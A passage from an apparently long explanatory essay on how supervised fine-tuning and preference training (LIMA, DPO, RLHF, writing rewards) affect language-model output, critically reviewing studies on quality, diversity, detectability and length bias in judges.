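| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

The last figure means that GPT-4's answer won outright 57% of the time. If a tie counts as half a win, LIMA's win rate against GPT-4 is between 21.5% (if the other 43% of comparisons were all ties) and 43% (if none were). Zhou and colleagues report that LIMA won more often than it lost against text-davinci-003, but the two had different base models, so some of that advantage may come from pretraining. A fairer comparison was with the same LLaMA base model trained on the Alpaca dataset's 52,000 demonstrations, 52 times as many as in LIMA's carefully selected set. LIMA won that comparison too.

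That selection relied heavily on human preferences. From Stack Exchange, the team took the top answer to highly rated questions, and only if its score was at least 10. They picked the Reddit stories by hand from among the most upvoted. So 550 of the 1,000 demonstrations had first won a popular vote, much as OpenAI's FeedME method kept only outputs that labelers rated 7 out of 7. In a test with a smaller model, filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Increasing the amount of filtered data up to sixteenfold brought no improvement. (ChatGPT did the grading.)

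The researchers also used their own judgement to decide when to stop training LIMA, choosing a version by reading its answers to 50 prompts. They ignored how well the model predicted human-written answers it had not seen, because those predictions got worse as its own answers improved. For the Reddit summaries, too, the probability that imitation training maximizes was a poor guide to what people preferred.

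LIMA also shows that a model can learn an impersonal assistant's voice from demonstrations, without preference training. Zhou and colleagues removed Stack Exchange answers containing "I" or "my" and wrote their own answers in a uniform tone, often opening with an acknowledgement of the question. The model could still write in other voices. Asked for a routine in the style of the comedian George Carlin about an electricity company, LIMA wrote that the company wanted him to use less power in summer, adding, "No thanks, I enjoy not dying of heat stroke." The line is livelier than anything in the InstructGPT samples, although the researchers chose which samples to print.

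LIMA was less reliable than a commercial product. It failed 6 of 50 prompts the researchers checked, and in 6 of 10 live conversations it stopped following instructions within three exchanges. Adding 30 sample dialogues to the training data cut failures in conversation from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1%. The improvement looks like what preference training did for the Reddit summaries, where it made good outputs more common, but here it came from demonstrations alone.

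### Does tuning only choose a format?

Zhou and colleagues call their interpretation of these results the superficial alignment hypothesis. They propose that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If they are right, preference training can only have improved text by making better use of the knowledge and abilities the base model already had.

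Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks whose answers a program can check. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on increasing numbers of school mathematics problems. About 100 examples fixed most of the formatting errors, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. The format was a fixed pattern of sub-questions followed by an answer, so the experiment doesn't show that 100 examples are enough to teach good prose.

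They also trained one copy of the base model on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. But GPT-4o, given LIMA's own instructions for judges, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. Evidently, a judge can prefer an assistant's manner so strongly that it overlooks wrong answers. LIMA's main results came from human judges, but few of them would have checked every claim either. GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model on questions that require combining several facts.

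These results led the researchers to call the hypothesis an oversimplification at best. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, think that both sides had been arguing about undefined terms, and offer a definition:

complexity of a task at score δ = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ

complexity given a model = length of the shortest such program when it can use the model's parameters

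The hypothesis is then that, for many hard tasks, the first length is large but the second is small. A prompt, a set of demonstrations and a file of changed parameters all count as part of a program, so their sizes can be compared. At roughly four characters per token, URIAL's prompt takes about 4 kilobytes, and LIMA's 750,000 tokens of training data take about 3 megabytes before compression. Both are tiny compared with the LLaMA model behind LIMA, which takes about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

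Vergara-Browne and colleagues cannot compute the shortest program that reaches a given score, so they search for short ones, which gives an upper limit on the length needed. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following. Pretraining made high scores possible, but reaching them from a base model could take programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. Once a model had been through all the later training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores. This fits the best-of-N results on the Reddit summaries. However, the method needs a score for every answer, and the only score available for prose is someone's judgement.

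A large jump in scores after tuning is weak evidence of a new ability, because a base model given an unsuitable prompt may score far below its ability. On *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, human graders gave DeepSeek V3's base model 2.7% and its tuned version 40.5%, but the two versions had different prompts and length limits.

Other work suggests that tuning changes more than format. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared checkpoints by intervening on their parameters, and traced a decline in models' judgements of texts to changes that post-training had made in early layers. In most cases the models still represented the information they needed, but tuning had changed how they used it. This decline counts against the format hypothesis as much as an improvement would.

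The distinction between SFT and reinforcement learning also doesn't match the distinction between new and old abilities. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced itself, while reinforcement learning may only amplify existing behaviour when it keeps the model close to its starting point, as RLHF does with a KL penalty. If so, demonstrations are sometimes the more powerful source of new abilities.

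### One hundred written comments

A reader who chooses between two summaries gives at most one bit of information, but a reader who writes a comment can say what is missing. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) used comments to improve summaries of Reddit posts from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset. InstructGPT summarized 100 posts, and the researchers wrote a comment on each summary. InstructGPT then wrote 20 revisions of each summary with the comment in its prompt.

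A separate model then turned the comment and each revision into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a program kept the revision closest to the comment. The team chose this measure because a comment often describes what the better summary would contain. This is best-of-N sampling with N = 20, except that similarity to the comment replaces the reward model's score. Finally, the team fine-tuned the largest plain GPT-3 on the 100 selected revisions.

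Evaluators compared summaries of 100 new posts with the ones that the posts' authors had written:

| System | Win rate against the authors' summaries | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19% | 3.9 points |
| InstructGPT | 35% | 4.8 points |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's first drafts | 44% | 5.0 points |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the selected revisions | 51% | 5.0 points |

The headline result is the rise from 19% to 51% with only 100 comments. But imitating InstructGPT's first drafts, which needs no comments, accounts for 25 of those 32 points. Comments and selection together added the other 7, which could be chance because each figure has a standard error of 5. In a direct comparison, evaluators preferred the model trained on revisions 57% of the time, which is also less than two standard errors above an even split.

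The evidence that comments improved the drafts themselves is stronger. Evaluators preferred the selected revisions to InstructGPT's first drafts 67% of the time, with a standard error of 3.1 points. In 72% of cases the revision used at least one point from the comment, compared with 15% when InstructGPT revised without seeing it. It is less certain whether fine-tuning on such a small set passes on that improvement.

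Human judgement had also shaped InstructGPT, which wrote both the drafts and the revisions, so the method adds a new kind of feedback to a model that had already learned from an older kind. It might work with a base model too, since plain GPT-3 did about as well as InstructGPT on an artificial test of following feedback. When told to remove specified words from a sentence, GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and InstructGPT 35.6%. Model size mattered far more, as no smaller version of either exceeded 9%.

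Judges preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to Reddit users' quick summaries 51% of the time, which is about even. The 2020 preference-trained model reached about 70% against summaries from the same source with a fraction of the parameters, but it was trained on tens of thousands of comparisons and rated by different judges. The fine-tuned model needed remarkably few comments, but the experiment doesn't show that they could have replaced the comparisons.

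### Bigger models and better data

The MT-Bench writing scores also provide evidence about pretraining, because URIAL's prompt stays the same while the base model changes. Going from Llama 2 7B to 70B raised the prompted writing score by 3.30 points, and going from Llama 3 8B to 70B raised it by 1.97. The same steps added only 0.45 and 1.10 for the tuned versions, partly because their scores were already close to the maximum. Larger base models therefore write much better when prompted, but tuning can make up for much of the difference in size, since the tuned Llama 3 8B outscored the prompted 70B, 8.70 to 8.10.

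GPT-4's base model scored only 6.10, so even a strong base model may not write well with only a prompt to guide it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best examples vary between base models, perhaps because of their pretraining, so URIAL's examples may have suited GPT-4 badly.

Pretraining data probably matters too, although the evidence about prose is slight. In the sample outputs from base models in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), the Qwen3 models wrote orderly, informative answers with numbered lists and a consistent persona, while the Llama 3 models repeated generic definitions or echoed the prompt. The paper attributes the contrast to pretraining. A few samples can't establish that, and the Qwen3 models could have picked up the numbered lists and consistent persona from ChatGPT output in their pretraining data.

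Commercial models offer a more famous case. GPT-4.5, whose prose Lambert rates slightly higher, was slow, as a very large model would be. In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the same model as a yardstick when a questioner at a meeting with developers raised users' complaints that GPT-5.2 wrote "unwieldy" and "hard to read" text. "I think we just screwed that up," he replied, as TechRadar's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI screwed up the writing quality on ChatGPT 5.2* and Futurism's *Regression to Mean* both quote him. He hoped that later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5 had. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he explained the decline as a trade-off, because OpenAI had put coding and reasoning first. (His earlier admission that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch of GPT-5, which Roytburg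 (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reported, followed a backlash over the model's colder persona.)

The quotation is well attested, but an executive's answer to complaints isn't controlled evidence. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 may differ in size, data and every later stage of training, so nobody outside OpenAI can attribute the decline to one of these. The remark still supports Lambert's view that writing suffers when developers give other goals priority. If both models had preference training, as OpenAI's assistants normally do, that stage can't by itself explain why one wrote worse.

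### Which gains the substitutes reach

Prompts and demonstrations are enough to make a model answer a single, ordinary request, organize the answer and stop, which is most of what readers first notice in an assistant. This is consistent with the InstructGPT evaluation, in which a crafted prompt accounted for about half of the improvement over plain GPT-3.

A base model given only a prompt is less consistent than the tuned models. It does worse on follow-up requests and under random sampling, and usually on writing tasks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closes much of this gap. With all 4,000 demonstrations, Zhao and colleagues' version of Mistral 7B v0.2 nearly matched the official tuned model on both the first request and the follow-up. SFT can therefore produce a dependable assistant without preference training, at least at that size and on that test.

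Human preferences are harder to do without than preference training. URIAL's examples imitate ChatGPT, and most of LIMA's demonstrations had won votes. Scheurer and colleagues relied on comments about what was wrong with each draft and on a model already shaped by labelers' judgements. The 4,000 demonstrations came from a process that used a model such as GPT-4-Turbo. Once people's choices have shown which answers they like, a developer can copy those answers with little effort, but none of these experiments shows how to find out which answers people like without asking anyone.

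They also provide almost no evidence on the dispute over lively or distinctive prose. Apart from LIMA's 150 stories and poems, the demonstrations were chosen to be helpful, unlike those in the experiments that fine-tune models on authors' books.

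## What the preference step adds in later models

To measure what preference training adds, researchers have to train an SFT model further on preferences, change as little else as possible, and compare the two models. Stiennon and colleagues did this in 2020, and OpenAI did something close to it for InstructGPT, both with people as judges. Researchers have since repeated the comparison on open models, with newer training methods and with rewards meant to improve writing. Most of them used an LLM judge, a language model that compares or scores outputs in place of people.

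### DPO

Many later pipelines replace PPO with direct preference optimization, or DPO, which uses the RLHF optimum in reverse. There, training has multiplied each text's starting probability by e^(score/β), up to a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the change in a text's probability reveals its score. The score is β times the log ratio of new to starting probability, plus the constant. Subtracting one answer's score from another's removes the constant, and putting the result into the reward model's loss gives

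loss = −log σ( β × [ log ratio of preferred text − log ratio of rejected text ] )

At the start of training both log ratios are zero, so the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the preferred answer's log ratio to 5 and lowers the rejected answer's to −5. The difference is then 10, which multiplied by β gives a score gap of 1. The predicted preference is 73% and the loss is 0.31, just as for a reward model with a 1-point gap. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less probable, provided the rejected one becomes less probable faster.

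The 2023 paper that introduced DPO tested it on the Reddit summaries from 2020. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. That result helped make preference training cheap enough for small laboratories. But it compares two ways of using preferences, so it gives little evidence of what either adds to SFT. DPO also has the same optimum as RLHF, so in theory it favours a popular style just as heavily.

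### Does the gain carry over to new inputs?

A model might learn to please judges only on the kind of request it trained on. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested this with Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. For summarization, they reused the Reddit posts, comparisons and β from the 2020 project. They tested the models on Reddit posts and on CNN/DailyMail news articles, which the models had not trained on. They also tested best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model to see whether any gain came from the reward model or from reinforcement learning.

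GPT-4 compared each summary with the human reference. Best-of-16 sampling did best on both Reddit and news, followed by RLHF and then SFT. All three lost about the same amount in the move to news, so RLHF kept its lead over SFT on unfamiliar material but was no more robust to the change. The reward model's agreement with people fell only slightly, from 75.8% of Reddit comparisons to 71.6% of news comparisons. Because best-of-16 sampling beat RLHF, the preference judgements can account for the gain on summaries without PPO.

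For instruction following, the team used models from AlpacaFarm, a project that released LLaMA models at successive stages of training. The SFT model had learned to imitate text-davinci-003. The team used three test sets: new instructions made in the same way as the training ones, the varied AlpacaEval collection, and "sequential instructions" that involve several connected steps. One sequential instruction is to explain a physics concept simply, give three uses for it, and describe its relationship with scaling laws.

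RLHF beat SFT on all three sets. On AlpacaEval, both models' scores against the reference answers fell by about the same amount, although RLHF's win rate in direct comparisons with SFT rose by about 3.5 points. On the sequential instructions, RLHF's performance dropped much less than SFT's. The paper's claim that RLHF generalizes better as inputs become less familiar depends heavily on this last set, and text-davinci-003 generated both its instructions and its reference answers.

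Kirk and colleagues mention two possible reasons for such an advantage but did not test either. First, reinforcement learning trains the model on its own outputs, including the odd ones it produces when a request is unfamiliar. Second, SFT may teach a model to assert things that contradict its own knowledge.

The paper includes a small check against human judgement, with 25 posts and 25 articles. Two people labelled every comparison with the reference.

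| Win rate against the reference | SFT model | RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, GPT-4 as judge | 40% | 40% |
| Reddit, people as judges | 40% | 48% |
| News, GPT-4 as judge | 8% | 24% |
| News, people as judges | 30% | 30% |

GPT-4 and the human labelers agreed on 69% to 74% of individual comparisons, which the team considered good and is about how often people agree with each other on this task. But the table shows that two judges can agree this often and still disagree about whether preference training helped. On news, GPT-4 gave RLHF three times as many wins as SFT, while people saw no difference. The sample is tiny (GPT-4's 24% and 8% are six wins and two), so this result neither refutes nor confirms the larger GPT-4 results.

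### Sixteen summaries of one post

The same study measured variety by sampling 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs at temperature 1. One measure counts how many different sequences of one to five words appear, with a correction for length. Another subtracts the summaries' average similarity in meaning from 1. A third uses a language model trained to spot contradictions, and is higher when the sentences in a set contradict each other more often.

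RLHF sharply reduced LLaMA's variety on the first two measures and made no meaningful difference to the third. The paper gives exact figures for a second model family, Meta's OPT. In the 6.7-billion-parameter version, variety of wording fell from 0.79 after SFT to 0.07 after RLHF, and variety of meaning fell from 0.45 to 0.06, which means the RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary 16 times.

This matters less for a summary than for a story, since a short post has only one or two main points. A uniform manner across different posts would be a more serious fault. The researchers measured this by taking one summary from each post, and found a much smaller gap. In the smallest OPT model, variety of meaning across posts fell from 0.73 to 0.63 after RLHF, but in the largest it was 0.73 both before and after, and variety of wording stayed at 0.87. LLaMA showed a small drop. Kirk and colleagues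 present this as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's outputs more alike whatever the input, but the effect is slight and disappears in the largest OPT model.

One of their results also conflicts with the theory that a stronger KL penalty preserves variety. When the team raised β from 0.05 to 0.5 and then to 1.0, the summaries became less varied and generally worse. A penalty set too low therefore doesn't fully explain the loss of variety in these models. The loss may depend on both the scores and how PPO searches for high ones.

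### Better rated, longer and easier to detect

Xu and Zubiaga (2025) asked in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* whether RLHF makes machine text harder to tell from human text. Like Kirk and colleagues, they used AlpacaFarm's models. Kirk and colleagues call the preferences human, but Xu and Zubiaga write that language models imitated human preferences, so the teams may have used different releases.

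They measured quality with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge based on GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. They measured detectability by running two detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and GPTZero, on 100 machine texts and 100 human texts. The detectability score is the probability that a detector ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

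| Measure | Base model | After SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 1.14% | 9.44% | 20.62% |
| Share of word sequences that are distinct | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Similarity in meaning between outputs | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Detection by Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Detection by GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

PPO more than doubled the SFT model's win rate. In log-odds, SFT added 2.20 and PPO added another 0.91. A gain of 0.91 implies that a judge would choose PPO's answer over the SFT model's 71% of the time. People preferred InstructGPT to its SFT model at a similar rate, 73.4%, but the formula behind the 71% estimate was only roughly right for InstructGPT's win rates and may be no better here.

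The paper prints answers to a question about which soil suits a cactus:

- The base model answered in six words that sandy soil is suitable.
- The SFT model wrote 35 words, adding drainage, acidity and compost.
- The PPO model repeated the SFT model's answer almost word for word and then went on to watering and sunlight, for a total of 85 words.

The question was only about soil. The additions also contradict each other a little, since one is to let the soil dry out completely and another is to water when the top few inches feel dry. A judge that rewards detail could well prefer this answer, so some of the rise in win rate may be due to longer answers.

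Length also makes the figures for variety harder to interpret. The share of distinct word sequences tends to fall as texts get longer, because common phrases recur, and this measure lacks the correction that Kirk and colleagues applied. PPO's outputs were slightly more varied in meaning than the SFT model's, although the paper's summary says that diversity fell on both measures. Longer texts are also easier for both detectors to classify. The human texts were answers to biomedical questions, so subject matter might have helped the detectors at every stage, but it can't explain the rise in detection from one stage to the next.

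A second experiment gave the opposite result on detection. Xu and Zubiaga trained their own models to answer questions from Stack Exchange, many of which involve code. Fast-DetectGPT's score fell from 0.89 after SFT to 0.84 after PPO, and GPTZero's fell from 0.82 to 0.72. So preference training doesn't always make text easier to recognize as a machine's. They conclude that RLHF improved quality on this task too, but they measured only overlap with the reference answers, and every overlap score fell after PPO. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, fell from 0.193 to 0.179. Overlap is a poor guide to quality, so these drops don't show that the answers got worse, but nothing they measured supports the claim that the answers improved.

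### Training a model to beat better writers

Nathan Lambert complains that in general-purpose preference training, judges weigh style against everything else they care about. Several teams have since tried rewards specific to writing.

In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to write long articles and stories. They started with assistants that Alibaba and Meta had already tuned, fine-tuned them on a large set of writing demonstrations, and then applied PPO. For each prompt, they collected answers from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 and sorted them by quality. During training, an LLM judge (Alibaba's Qwen-Plus) compared the model's text with one of these answers and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. After a win, the judge compared the model's next attempt at that prompt with a slightly better answer. The judge always read the model's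 text second, because LLM judges tend to favour whichever text comes first.

The team then used three writing benchmarks that LLM judges score out of 100. The table shows the average of the three and the score on the creative writing benchmark.

| Model | Average: original assistant | Average: after SFT | Average: after PPO | Creative: after SFT | Creative: after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.88 | 82.17 | 84.49 | 70.24 | 73.19 |
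| Qwen2.5 14B | 72.92 | 85.99 | 88.53 | 79.27 | 83.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.39 | 84.04 | 87.29 | 77.70 | 82.67 |

SFT raised the average by 12 to 19 points and PPO by another 2 to 3. PPO's gain, which came from comparing the models' texts with good answers, is small, but further training to copy good answers did not produce it. The team tested this with the kind of control that Stiennon and colleagues could not afford. They doubled the demonstrations for the 7-billion-parameter model from 12,000 to 24,000, and its average slipped from 82.17 to 82.00. They also fine-tuned the SFT models on the PPO prompts and the high-quality answers used for comparison in PPO. The Qwen model again scored 82.00 and the Llama model 84.07, both almost unchanged.

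This is the best evidence in these studies that preference training can add something to writing that more demonstrations don't. But other models wrote these demonstrations, so the result may not hold for demonstrations by good human authors.

The gain depended heavily on how the reward judged each text. On WritingBench, one of the three benchmarks, the SFT model scored 83.71. A reward that graded each text by itself raised the score to only 84.50, while one that compared the text with a rival answer raised it to 86.98. When the rival was the best available answer from the start, the score fell to 82.51, below the SFT model's, because the model's answers won too rarely for it to learn much.

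The team took some care to avoid circular grading. The benchmarks used different models as judges from Qwen-Plus, which supplied the reward, and replacing Qwen-Plus with DeepSeek-V3 in that role gave an average of 84.30, almost the same as before. Qwen-Plus agreed with human judges at a rate of 0.75. People also compared the trained models with their strongest SFT competitors on 100 prompts and preferred the trained models more often. These results make it unlikely that the models merely learned one judge's quirks, but they could still have learned preferences that all the LLM judges share.

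### A judge that has to give its reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and two Chinese universities, reports the largest gain in creative writing. It studies reward models that write out reasons before choosing between two texts. Developers usually train them to make the same choices as people, regardless of the reasons the models give.

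In one example, the task was to write advertisements for something called "Tips", with a limit of 100. Human experts preferred one set mainly because the other left out the name and broke the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same set, but its explanation cited the emoji and labelled options as strengths and included none of the experts' four reasons. The larger o3's explanation included three of them.

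Training a reward model on choices alone made its reasoning worse. Before training, its reasons covered 25% of those that human experts had given. Afterwards they covered 21%, and the share of reasons that praised one text without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second reward model on a combined target:

judge's reward = match with the human reasons × (1 if it makes the human choice, otherwise 0)

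Coverage of the human reasons rose to 37%. The team then gave a Qwen base model a small amount of SFT and trained copies with reinforcement learning, using each reward model. They tested the resulting models on Arena Hard v2, an LLM-judged benchmark with separate parts for difficult requests and creative writing.

| Model | Difficult requests | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| After light SFT | 12.61% | 41.12% |
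| After training with the choices-only reward | 19.10% | 62.00% |
| After training with the reasons-and-choices reward | 21.22% | 69.08% |

The rise in creative writing from 41.12% to 69.08% is far larger than any gain in *Writing-RL*. The scales differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the difference in starting points may matter more. The Qwen model had only enough SFT to follow basic instructions, which left preference training much to improve. About three quarters of the rise (20.88 of 27.96 points) came with the ordinary choices-only reward.

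The researchers attribute the remaining 7 points to constraints hidden in creative prompts, such as required elements and strict word limits, which a more careful judge enforces. If they are right, at least that part of the gain comes from following the prompt, not necessarily from livelier prose.

The training data support the same conclusion. They came from a general dataset of human preferences that covers conversation, code, science and several languages, with no part devoted to creative writing. When the team used GPT-5 to break the annotators' comments into separate reasons, they told it to keep specific faults and drop vague impressions. A similar clean-up of a separate set of creative writing judgements, used to test the reward models, removed the remark that a film review "flows naturally". This filtering makes sense for a judge that has to cite evidence, but it would seldom keep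 a reader's response to the sound of the prose.

### Greetings, with people as judges

In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Chinese greetings, both for popular occasions such as the New Year and for less common ones such as buying a new car. Their rubric gives 30% of the weight to language, 30% to creativity, and the rest to emotional resonance, cultural fit and richness of content. Their judges therefore assessed creative qualities directly, unlike the labelers of the 2020 summaries.

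The team tried two rewards. For the first, several language-model agents argued for and against each greeting, another agent judged the arguments, and the team trained a reward model on the resulting preferences. For the second, an LLM judge scored greetings directly, using written principles that the team had refined by having the judge identify deliberately bad greetings. Human experts then assessed the finished models.

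| Training | Rated excellent, popular occasions | Rated excellent, other occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| SFT | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the LLM judge | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with the LLM judge, no SFT | 95.0% | 92.4% |

After SFT, the preference step added between 3 and 5 percentage points. Every percentage is a multiple of 0.2, which is consistent with the experts rating 500 greetings in each group. If they did, the gains with the reward model are about two and a half standard errors, and the 3-point gain with the LLM judge could be due to chance.

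More surprisingly, the last row shows that reinforcement learning with the LLM judge, without any SFT on greetings, did slightly better than SFT followed by either kind of reinforcement learning. When SFT comes first, it accounts for most of the improvement, but on this task the preference step could produce all of it alone. Training with the reward model, however, failed to converge without SFT. The result also depended on a starting model that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions.

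The systems behind the two rewards also served as automatic judges, so their scores show what happens when the judge resembles the reward. On greetings for popular occasions, the debating agents' scores showed a gain of only 0.2 points over SFT for their own reward model, while the experts' scores showed 4.6. On greetings for other occasions, the agents' scores showed a gain of 9.2 points and the experts' showed 5.0. A judge related to the reward can evidently overstate or understate the gain.

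### How much of the gain people have confirmed

Log-odds compare the stages more fairly when scores are shares of wins or of excellent ratings, because percentages make improvements near the top look small. On this scale, PPO supplied 29% of the AlpacaFarm models' total gain over the base model. In the greetings, the preference step with the reward model supplied 26% of the gain over the original assistant for popular occasions and 23% for the others. The low end of the estimate for InstructGPT is also roughly a quarter. These shares all count SFT first, and the greetings show how much that order can matter.

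The size of the gain from preference training depends on the SFT that came before it. The gain was large on Arena Hard after light SFT, moderate for the AlpacaFarm models, and small after the heavy SFT in *Writing-RL*. A large reported improvement may therefore mean that the SFT was weak.

| Study and task | Who judged | How close the judge was to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, summaries and instructions | GPT-4, with people on 50 inputs | Reward models trained on other preference data |
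| Xu and Zubiaga, instructions | A judge based on GPT-4 | Preferences that they describe as imitated by language models |
| Lei and colleagues, long-form writing | Several LLM judges, with people on 100 prompts | Different models from the one that gave the reward |
| Wang and colleagues, creative writing | An LLM judge | Reward model trained on human choices and reasons |
| Wei and colleagues, greetings | Human experts and both reward systems | The automatic judges supplied the rewards |

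Human raters have confirmed a gain over SFT for short summaries and everyday requests, in the large studies from 2020 and 2022, and more recently for greetings. The human evidence for long-form writing is a comparison on 100 prompts. The only evidence for the largest reported gain in creative writing is an LLM judge's evaluation.

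## Rating gains that are not gains in quality

Much of the recent evidence for preference training comes from LLM judges, and many of the human ratings come from people who read quickly. Both kinds of judge can give higher ratings to text that is no better. They may reward length, or accept a confident but wrong answer. Training can also produce outputs that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

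### A reward for length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of PPO's benefit comes from making answers longer. They trained LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of comparisons:

- WebGPT's published data, with 19,600 human choices between answers to general questions.
- Stack, with 100,000 pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the better one.
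- RLCD, with 40,000 pairs of conversational replies. A model wrote both replies in each pair, one of them after an instruction to be unhelpful or something similar.

PPO lengthened the answers in all three settings. To test whether it also improved them, the researchers grouped answers of similar length and compared the reward model's scores for PPO and SFT answers within each group. If PPO wrote better answers at every length, most of the rise in score would remain. Only 2% remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the SFT answers were already close to the length limit. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from the two models were of similar length, but it was still only 15% for a version of PPO with a stronger KL penalty, which wrote much shorter answers.

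The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

reward = 1 − | length / target length − 1 |

With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens scores 1 and one of 78 tokens scores 0.5. The table shows how often prompted language models, acting as simulated annotators, preferred each system's answers to the SFT model's. Average length in tokens is in brackets.

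| System | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length formula without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The formula did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, which undermines the claim that the comparisons had taught these models what people value. This doesn't mean that the annotators simply preferred longer answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight SFT answers did no better than an ordinary SFT answer, even though it was longer than the formula-trained model's answer. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, which led the model to fill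 the extra space with description. If they are right, some of the improvement was real, but little of it came from human judgement.

Much of the extra length was also unnecessary. When the researchers rescaled the reward during training, the WebGPT answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230, and the simulated annotators rated them about as highly (49% against 51%).

The reward models were weak. On WebGPT, the standard one identified the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, and its scores correlated with length at 0.72. The researchers retrained it on data in which longer answers were no more likely to be preferred. The correlation with length disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack, the reward model retrained this way was 61.9% accurate, so it had learned something besides length.

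OpenAI's reward model for Reddit summaries was better than these, since it agreed with labelers far more often than a rule of picking the longer summary did. But it still undervalued good cuts. Stiennon and colleagues tested it on summaries that labelers had edited to improve them. When the edit made a summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model did so only 62.6% of the time (76.2% and 66.0% in an appendix). When the edit made the summary longer, people preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time and the reward model 89.2%. Much of improving prose is cutting, so a model trained on this score is rewarded too little for being concise.

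The limit of 48 tokens kept this bias from doing much harm in 2020, and the model still won about 65% of comparisons with the references after a correction for length. Chat assistants have no such limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prints answers by two versions of Tülu 3, a family of open models, to a question about what RLHF is. The SFT version wrote four paragraphs. The DPO version wrote nearly twice as many words, including a numbered list of five points and lists of applications and challenges, although its developers had used a form of DPO that controls for length. Lambert says that the two answers contain similar information. The longer one does explain how a model learns from pairs of outputs, which the SFT version only mentions, but a reader who asked for a definition doesn't need the material on robotics and recommendation systems.

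Lambert argues that developers have been too quick to dismiss such changes as just style. Average users often like longer, more complete answers, and he thinks making a model more fun to use is valuable. He also cites Llama 3's chat models as evidence that people don't always reward length. These models did very well in public voting, which he says observers attribute to their being more succinct and clever than their rivals.

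### Correcting the scores

Length can easily change a model's ranking on AlpacaEval, the LLM-judged benchmark that Xu and Zubiaga used. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo is the benchmark's baseline, so it scores 50% against itself, but it scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give detail.

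Claude 2.1 rose from 15.7% to 24.4% when asked for detail, a gain of 0.55 in log-odds without further training. In Xu and Zubiaga's experiment, PPO gained 0.91 in log-odds over SFT and also lengthened the outputs. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but asking for more words can evidently produce a gain of the same order as preference training.

Dubois and colleagues correct for this with a regression like the one that Stiennon and colleagues fitted for the Reddit summaries:

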